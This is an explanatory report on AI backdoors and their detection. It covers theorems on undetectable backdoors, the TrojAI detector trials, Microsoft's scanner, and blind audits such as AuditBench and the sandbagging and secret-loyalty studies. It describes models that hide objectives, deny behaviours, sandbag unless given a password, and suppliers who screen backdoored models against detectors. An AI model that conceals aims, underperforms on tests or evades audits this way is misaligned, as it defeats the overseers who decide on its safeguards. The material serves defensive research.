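Passing such a test is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. At this distance, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models can catch at most 6% of altered ones. By the formula given earlier, a pass at best multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.94/0.95, or about 0.99, which lowers a probability of one in 100 to about one in 101.

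#### Which networks the theorem covers

The theorem applies to feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers once in order, if they meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and training never changes this matrix. The layer must also compress the input, turning *n* numbers into a much smaller number, *m*.
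- The remaining layers must roughly preserve differences. If two sets of numbers entering these layers are a distance *r* apart, the final outputs must be between *αr* and *βr* apart, for some fixed positive numbers *α* and *β*. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. Training can otherwise set these layers freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

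Bogdanov and colleagues point to precedents for each constraint. Engineers use random compression to shrink data while roughly preserving the distances between items, and some limit how much a network can magnify small changes to make it more robust. Digital inputs are always discrete at some level of precision.

Even so, the constraints exclude most networks in current use. An ordinary ReLU erases the differences between negative numbers, so Bogdanov and colleagues use a variant that shrinks those differences instead. A classifier that sorts images into ten categories would probably have to compress again in a later layer, which would also break the requirement to preserve differences. Developers usually train a language model's first layer along with the rest, so the theorem does not cover such models.

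#### What the supplier gains

The backdoor in this theorem lets its holder take any input and find a different one for which the model gives almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an attacker could use these pairs, called collisions, to cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system.

The theorem gives two guarantees, here called closeness and exclusivity. Closeness means that the total variation distance between honest and altered models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This guarantee does not depend on any problem being hard. It also means that an altered model is about as accurate as an honest one, since a larger difference in accuracy would reveal the alteration.

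Exclusivity means that nobody else can feasibly find collisions as close as the supplier's. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor's strength, which is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference in the supplier's own pairs. A strength above 1 means that the supplier can do something that outsiders cannot. The theorem puts the strength at no less than about

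2<sup>*n*/*m*</sup> / (√(*nm*) · *B*),

again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where *B* measures how much the later layers distort distances. The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio *n*/*m*. This guarantee does need a hardness assumption, because an outsider with unlimited time could find the supplier's collisions by trying every input. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm solves the hardest cases of certain lattice problems.

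An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the collisions and still be unable to detect the backdoor, because honest networks of this design contain collisions too. The first layer reduces so many possible inputs to so few numbers that some pairs of inputs must produce almost identical outputs, and altered networks have about as many of these pairs as honest ones. Finding such a pair therefore does not prove that anyone tampered with the network. The supplier has the advantage of knowing a pair from the start, but the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

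A trainer could also use the same property honestly, to prove authorship of a model by revealing a collision that nobody else could have found.

#### How much this means at realistic sizes

Closeness applies to large networks that compress their input strongly. For √(*m*/*n*) to equal 0.01, the first layer must reduce every 10,000 input numbers to one, so an image with three million values would have to shrink to 300.

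Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Their first layer turned 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, for which √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57. If that were the distance, the best test would be right about 79% of the time. The true distance could be larger or smaller because the formula leaves out constants, and they left calculating it for specific sizes to future work. The demonstration shows that a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. A simple classifier using the network's outputs was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

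Bogdanov and colleagues also tested exclusivity on single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The supplier's colliding pairs were roughly 200 to 400 million times closer than the best pairs found by three methods that don't use the key. A fourth method, based on a standard lattice algorithm, can recover the supplier's secret in small networks if the backdoor is too strong. They expect rounding errors to make this method fail beyond about 50 inputs.

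However, these experiments do not demonstrate both guarantees at once. Their backdoors were much stronger than the theorem allows, and at that strength the honest and altered networks are no longer statistically close. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that telling the networks apart would still be computationally infeasible, but they have not proved it.

Statistical undetectability is also weaker than the 2022 definition in one respect, because an advantage of about √(*m*/*n*) is small in a large network but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues found a quick test that achieves roughly this advantage by measuring the overall size of the first layer's weights. An examiner with many independently made models from one supplier, either all honest or all altered, could combine the results, but a user who downloads one model cannot. The combined advantage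 grows at most with about the square root of the number of models, so at a distance of 0.01 a reliable verdict would take something like 10,000 models.

### What the theorems leave out

Most of these theorems concern a classifier that gives a wrong answer or a network that confuses two inputs. Such errors could do serious damage in a loan system or a malware filter, but they are much simpler than what people fear from a hostile agent, such as stealing data over several days while appearing to do its job. Only the theorem for obfuscated language models comes close to covering such behaviour. Hu and colleagues made agents run an attacker's command, but did not prove that their backdoor was undetectable.

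These backdoors also need a key holder to supply the triggering input. The theorems therefore do not cover a model that turns malicious on its own in an ordinary situation, such as when it first gains access to a bank account. An examiner may be able to imitate that situation in a test, but cannot feasibly produce a cryptographic trigger without the key. Users can make a backdoor harder to trigger by controlling who can send inputs to the model, although this is difficult for an agent that reads web pages and email.

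An undetectable backdoor may also give its holder no special power. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that this is true of the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. An outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof of undetectability still stands, but the backdoor is redundant because the network is easy to fool without it. The 2022 paper did not compare the key holder with a skilled outsider, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues made backdoor strength part of their definition.

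Undetectability is always defined relative to some honest way of making a model, and users can decline designs for which it has been proved. Users who refuse obfuscated models and networks with a frozen random first layer avoid the backdoors covered by the white-box theorems of 2024 and July 2026. Two other 2026 papers, one of them *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the approach to practical image classifiers, though Bogdanov and colleagues note that these results rely on different assumptions and on computational or experimental evidence of undetectability. None of these theorems rules out a successful detector for an ordinary language model with readable weights, but none provides one, and a supplier can still use backdoor methods without a proof of undetectability.

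Even if a backdoor is provably undetectable, it may still be possible to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that researchers should look for ways to disable backdoors without finding them first.

### If the hardness assumptions fail

All of these results except closeness depend on problems that researchers believe are hard but have not proved to be hard. The main evidence is that many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. AI has made that evidence less reassuring. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and were not expected to. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

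The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which assumptions have weakened. It does exclude the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rely on different mathematics, and several use lattices, so the statement gives no direct reason to doubt the lattice assumptions behind the white-box theorems, or the existence of one-way functions in general.

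In late November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, one of which describes a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, gave its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows as *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than exponentially. The attack is useless in practice against the current NIST standards, since it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break even their smallest versions.

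The backdoor theorems assume only that lattice problems are hard for general lattices, including unstructured ones. Anthropic reported no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. According to CIRG, some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of these systems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) also reports that three of the four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. So far, the lattice assumptions behind the backdoor theorems look somewhat better supported than before.

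CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard NP-complete logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The attack does not contradict the backdoor theorems, which assume only that no algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the refutation shows that a conjecture can fail after decades of acceptance.

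Breaking one cryptographic scheme would usually not overturn a theorem about undetectable backdoors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The black-box theorem of 2022 requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, and any one-way function is enough to build one, so a supplier could switch to another scheme. But in models already in circulation, backdoors that depended on the broken scheme might become detectable.

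If one-way functions turned out not to exist, the black-box theorem would no longer rule out a general detector, but someone would still have to invent one. Users would also lose most modern encryption and the digital signatures they rely on to check where software came from.

Backdoored networks would remain statistically close to honest ones even if lattice problems became easy. Outsiders could then find the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, and the supplier would lose any exclusive power over the model. But honest networks of the same design would also contain such collisions, so finding them would not reveal which suppliers had cheated. Anyone could exploit both kinds of network.

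## Controlled tests of automated backdoor detectors

The theorems about undetectable backdoors cover only certain kinds of network, so they don't show how well detectors work on ordinary models. TrojAI measured this. It was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. Research teams built detectors, programs that estimate the probability that a given model contains a backdoor. Independent testers then ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen.

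### How the tests worked

NIST ran the tests in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. For each round, the testers trained a set of models and put backdoors into roughly half of them. In the first round, in June 2020, the teams received 1,000 models to learn from, and NIST withheld another 200 for testing. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection, so the teams could not examine the withheld models by hand to find backdoors that their detectors had missed.

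According to Reese and colleagues, the testers trained 19,264 models over the whole programme. The earliest models recognised artificial traffic signs in street scenes, and their triggers were coloured shapes or a colour filter over the whole picture. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware filters and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Producing many large models is expensive, so the language-model round of April 2024 had only 12 models for the teams to learn from and 12 for the test.

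The main score was the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. IARPA had first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but found that detectors lost marks for poorly calibrated probabilities even when their yes-or-no answers were right.

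A high ROC-AUC is of limited use to somebody who has downloaded a single model, because they have nothing to rank it against and must decide what probability is high enough to reject it. A threshold that suits NIST's models may be wrong for a model downloaded from a stranger.

### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis detector checks a model for backdoors without running it. It calculates summary numbers from the weights, such as the average and largest values in each layer, and passes them to a classifier. The classifier has learned from labelled examples which numbers tend to accompany a backdoor, and it outputs the probability that the model has one. Once the classifier is trained, checking a new model takes very little time.

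One team examined only the last layer of image classifiers, which has a row of weights for each label. If a trigger makes a classifier label any image as a speed-limit sign, the row for that label must respond to a much wider range of images than the other rows, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. A standard outlier test shows whether one row's total stands out.

Another team trained a simple classifier on the most informative individual weights. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of the six rounds for which Reese and colleagues report results. In the other round, which mixed several object-detection designs and datasets, it scored 0.52, while the best competing detector scored 0.93.

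Detection is difficult partly because two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order, so the weight in a given position may have a different role in each. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised the team's score on one set of digit-recognition networks from 0.54 to 0.87.

Weight analysis becomes less effective at detecting backdoors as models grow. If a small network needs most of its weights for its main task, a backdoor changes those weights noticeably. A large network has many weights that its main task barely uses, and a backdoor's effects can be spread thinly among them. Reese and colleagues found that these effects become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

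The classifier also has fewer examples to learn from when the models are large. It can learn which differences between clean and backdoored models recur if it has 1,000 small networks to compare. But when it has only 12 language models of about 7 billion weights each, countless differences will separate the two groups by coincidence, and the classifier has little basis for choosing among them.

Detecting a backdoor is easier if the model was fine-tuned from one whose weights are available, because an examiner can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. This helps a downloader who trusts the original. Even then, weight analysis gives only a probability that a backdoor exists, and does not produce a trigger that the user could test to confirm the alarm.

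### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by working backwards from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, a typical search works as follows:

1. The detector takes a few clean images and picks a label that an attacker might want the model to give them.
2. It adds the same patch to every image and calculates how each pixel of the patch should change to make that label more likely.
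3. It adjusts the patch slightly and repeats the calculation many times, while trying to keep the patch small.
4. If a small patch reliably produces the chosen label, the detector treats it as a possible trigger.

The search minimises *E* + *λS*, where *E* measures how far the model is from giving the chosen label, *S* is the size of the patch, and *λ* sets how much size matters. The patch must be small because one covering the whole image could change any classifier's answer.

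Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The main drawback is that the method is slow, since the detector may have to repeat its search for every label or pair of labels. For object detection, existing tools needed an average of 50 hours per model, while the round allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising candidates, and scored 0.93 in the round where the simple weight classifier scored 0.52.

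Words cannot be changed gradually the way pixels can, so the same team's text detector, PICCOLO, represents an unknown word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. The words with the largest weights become candidates for the trigger. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models for language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

For large language models, the team built BAIT, which looks for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. Training a model to give one fixed response makes each word of that response a strong cue for the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to ordinary prompts. If one starting token leads to the same highly probable sentence whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. The method assumes the hidden response is fixed, so it is not designed to detect a backdoor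 that makes a model write subtly insecure code.

### Perfect scores and less reliable backdoors

The best detectors from four teams, including BAIT, had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in the April 2024 language-model round. Each backdoor in that round paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the testers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time.

Twelve test models are also too few to show that a detector rarely fails. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses 39% of backdoored models would catch all six about one time in 20.

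The testers later ran the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors had fallen short of the 95% requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the backdoors were far less reliable than in the original test set, but the median fall in ROC-AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05. Less reliable backdoors are therefore not always harder to find, but a detector that scores perfectly on one set of models may do worse on another set that differs in a single respect.

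### Probes trained on known behaviour

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. It detects whether a backdoor is active on a particular input, rather than whether the model contains one.

TrojAI's testers built probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. For each backdoor, they recorded the model's internal activity on texts that triggered it and texts that did not, then averaged each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe scores a new input by how far the model's activity on that input lies in that direction.

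The testers measured the probes at every layer and took the best result for each backdoor, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The ROC-AUC averaged 0.935, but it varied greatly with one choice in how the testers had trained the backdoors, averaging 0.998 for one option and 0.865 for the other. The other training settings they examined, such as the number of passes over the data, were much less strongly associated with the result.

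*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar success with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. The researchers, from Inria in Paris, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch in language.

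In both studies, the researchers already had the trigger and could produce as many examples of the hidden behaviour as they needed. Someone who downloads a stranger's model has no such examples. These probes could help a developer block a known backdoor during use, but their high scores are little evidence that they could find an unknown one.

### Natural Trojans and false alarms

Some clean models behave as if they had backdoors. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, come from the false shortcuts described earlier. Trigger inversion searches for small patterns that change a model's answer, so it may flag a pattern that nobody planted.

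Real and natural triggers can be hard to tell apart. In object detection, a natural trigger, a patch found by searching a clean model, can succeed more than half the time. The Purdue and Massachusetts team's reconstructions of real triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone could not separate the two, so the team's detector also used the model's confidence in its changed answer.

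The team built another tool, Ex-Ray, to check whether a suspected trigger imitates an ordinary difference between two categories. Suppose a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses, and a patch makes it mistake Alex for Brian. If the patch affects the same internal features as Brian's real nose, Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural. Adding Ex-Ray to one existing detector improved its accuracy by between 17% and 41%.

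To limit such confusion, TrojAI's testers made their models as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could and excluded models that were not accurate enough. Public sharing sites don't screen models this way, so false alarms may be more common there.

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose a site hosts two million models, one in 10,000 of which has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 180 backdoored models and about 100,000 clean ones. Investigating all of them would be impractical, although some false alarms would reveal real flaws that the makers could fix.

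### Overfitting and the limits of the programme

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of the models its makers developed it on instead of general signs of a backdoor. To measure this, the testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several did well on their own round and poorly on the others, even though the basic task was the same. One team's later detectors transferred better than its early ones.

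The detectors also tended to do better on the models the teams had received than on the sealed ones. The testers kept two sealed sets and allowed repeated submissions against only one. Scores on that set were not much better than on the other, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to it by trial and error.

Many detectors worked well despite changes in a model's design or source data. But Reese and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to other conditions, including the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the number of passes over the data, and the trigger's characteristics. Someone who downloads a model usually knows few of these details and so cannot tell whether the conditions suit a detector. Adapting a method from images to text also required substantial new work.

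The perfect scores of April 2024 came from models of about 7 billion parameters with fixed phrases as triggers. The programme did not evaluate larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or agents. Despite the scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

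Other research supports the concern about triggers based on meaning, such as telling the model that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Someone who downloads a model would face a harder task, since they wouldn't know the harmful behaviour either.

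Reese and colleagues leave cryptographic backdoors to future research. They expect detection to be especially hard when an examiner has few or no example models to learn from. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems also influenced the programme's later decision to put more effort into removing backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner designed to work with little more than a model's files. It needs no example models and no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner exploits memorisation. Language models can reproduce parts of their training text, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced the examples that had planted the backdoor more readily than they reproduced clean examples.

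The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the short marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings to obtain varied outputs, which often contain fragments of training text.
2. It collects strings of characters that recur in those outputs.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become less varied, or its output may differ sharply from its usual reply.
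4. It tries the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough.

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones. It detected 36 (87.8%) of the 41 models that responded to a trigger by repeating a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six that responded by writing insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, although one came close to the threshold.

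These encouraging figures cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same response, and differed only in their underlying model and training method. The 87.8% is therefore much weaker evidence of how well the scanner works on different backdoors than of how well it works on different models. The false-alarm result is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 20. The researchers checked the clean models only with the score for fixed responses, so the insecure-code test has no measured false-alarm rate.

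Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT on three families of models. BAIT detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoored models, while the scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. On another family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Researchers may run their own tool more skilfully than a competitor's. Still, BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI and mixed results here, which is another reason not to assume that a detector's score will carry over to new models.

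Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the hidden response is fixed, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The study focuses on fixed triggers and does not cover triggers that depend on context or suppliers who adapt to the scanner.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by a prompt's subject and tone. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, and Microsoft does not claim that the scanner covers this kind of backdoor. The result suggests that leaked text is a weak clue when the trigger is not a fixed phrase.

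### When the supplier can run the detector first

If a supplier runs a detector first and releases only the backdoored models that pass, the detector's detection rate on those models is zero. Microsoft's scanner, for example, caught 36 of the 41 backdoored models with a fixed response. If a supplier had made the same 41 models and released only the five that passed, the same scan would flag none of the models users received. A better scanner would only have reduced the number of models the supplier could release.

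A controlled test estimates how often a detector flags the testers' backdoored models, but a user needs to know how often it would flag those that a hostile supplier would release. A supplier who can run the detector will choose models that it is unlikely to flag. Testing more of the testers' models makes the estimate more precise, but does not measure how often the detector would flag the supplier's models.

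Users could keep their detector secret or combine several detectors. In TrojAI's tests, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed combinations from a single team, so variety probably helps. A supplier who cannot run the exact detector can no longer guarantee that it will miss the backdoor, but the detection rate is still unknown because the supplier may have checked the model with similar tools. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from measuring the detector's errors.

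Users do gain an advantage over time, because a supplier cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded, and a detector invented later may expose a backdoor in them. It therefore makes sense to rescan models as detectors improve, although a later discovery cannot undo harm that a model has already caused.

The argument is weaker for attackers who do not control the finished model. Somebody who poisons public web text cannot scan the model before release or choose which version the developer releases. Measured detection rates are probably a better guide to such attacks, and to attacks by careless suppliers who copy published backdoors, as long as the backdoors resemble those in the tests.

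## Blind audits and public contests to find hidden behaviour

In an audit, human investigators search a model for hidden behaviour. They can follow up whatever looks odd, combine several tools and drop a theory that fails, so they may find behaviour that a detector, which applies the same procedure to every model, would miss.

Researchers measure how well audits work by running them blind. One group, the red team, trains a model with a hidden aim or behaviour. Another group, the blue team, receives the model and has a limited time to find out what the red team did to it. Since the red team knows the answer, the organisers can check the blue team's conclusions.

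Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an early blind audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They had trained their model to conceal its aim of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores answers instead of giving good answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four blue teams found this aim. Lamerton and Roger (2026) write in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never revealed the aim under realistic conditions, but methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover it.

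### How sparse autoencoders work

For each token a language model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands. An auditor would like to read from this list what the model is representing, such as a place name or a suspicion that the user is lying. The individual numbers are little help because each contributes to many features, in ways that depend on the context. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has separate units.

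A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. If *x* is the original list, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*k*</sub>*d*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is a number, zero or greater, that gives the strength of that pattern for this token. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus *λ* times the sum of the *f* values. The second term pushes most *f* values to zero, so only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers then read the texts on which a pattern is most active and give it a label, such as "legal contracts" or "flattery". An auditor can run ordinary prompts through the model and look for active patterns that have no obvious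 connection to the prompt.

The labels on a sparse autoencoder's features are guesses, and its approximation leaves some of the model's activity unexplained. It also describes only the activity that a particular input produces. If the auditor never supplies the trigger, the features involved in the hidden behaviour may stay inactive.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model sandbags if it conceals its abilities during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few. Taylor, Black and colleagues held a blind audit to find out whether current methods would expose a sandbagging model (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic.

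The red team prepared five language models, two of which sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, they had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that they had the ability and were not using it. The other three models were harmless and had kept their abilities, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. To win outright, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each harmless model, and give evidence that a referee found clear enough.

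In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' test answers, try prompts that might bring out better performance, and run linear probes for deception on the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. Guessing by coin toss would do that badly or worse about 19% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the audit was better than guessing.

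The black-box methods failed because the sandbaggers' answers closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model. The harmless models' odd habits also looked suspicious in the transcripts. The probes did better and indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but the odd habits triggered them too. The blue team had no reliable way to decide which alarms to trust.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. This training exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, because a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting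 it.

The auditors did better in an earlier practice round, when the red team made only a token effort to deceive them. Black-box methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. The difference between the rounds supports the argument that detection rates for careless suppliers do not apply to determined ones.

The study used only ten models and one blue team across both rounds, so it cannot give a general success rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models which respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons. They add that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that learned to do so by accident. Direct training is the relevant case for someone who has downloaded a stranger's model, because a hostile supplier can train a model that way.

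### Automated investigators

Human audits are slow to repeat, and a team that has learned the answer cannot audit the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it many more models to investigate. Their benchmark, AuditBench, was released in February 2026 and contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours and usually denies it when asked. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is inventing citations about AI safety. A third is giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

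The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The basic set allowed only ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool.

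| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets instructions and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message instead of a reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model continues a reply whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
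| The same three tools, without a helper | The agent has to think of the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports of 50 conversations from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all had a helper, another language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. None of these tools needed access to the audited model's weights or internal activity. User sampling, for example, exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. When this model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely succeeded with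 chat alone.

White-box tools did less well. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the models that most strongly resisted confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, after noticing features related to regulation and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model.

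Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations:

- The agent often ignored a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, it never tried it.
- Noisy tools distracted it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It became better at spotting a model that gave way to users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals, in 37 instead of 60. Honesty steering could make a model confess to faults it did not have.
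- Evidence did not always suggest the right theory. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable agent might close part of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Agents have improved a great deal since Claude Haiku 4.5, so the success rates in the table probably understate what an automated audit could achieve at the end of 2026.

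The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, which a hostile supplier would try to match, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

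AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this. It also allows the agent ten guesses, but an auditor who reported ten possible hidden behaviours in every downloaded model would be of little use to someone deciding whether to run it. The sandbagging audit did include harmless models, and its blue team accused all of them.

### Loyalty to one politician

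Several of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger studied a rarer and more dangerous one, which they call a narrow secret loyalty. They altered models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters so that the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, but otherwise behaved as normal assistants. An ordinary backdoor often links a fixed phrase to a fixed response, but here both the wording of the conversation and the harmful advice could vary.

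The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, at most 2.5% of conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using auditors with different amounts of inside knowledge. The least informed auditor knew only that models can have hidden aims. The others knew that models can have secret loyalties, and some of those auditors also knew either the conditions that activated the loyalty or the name of the politician. All of the auditors used five fixed black-box techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion and user sampling. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model.

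Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing with any technique on any model, even when they knew the activating conditions. Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but every combination of technique and model had zero successes. When auditors knew the name, the highest success rate was 17% (five of 30), from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Many combinations still had no successes.

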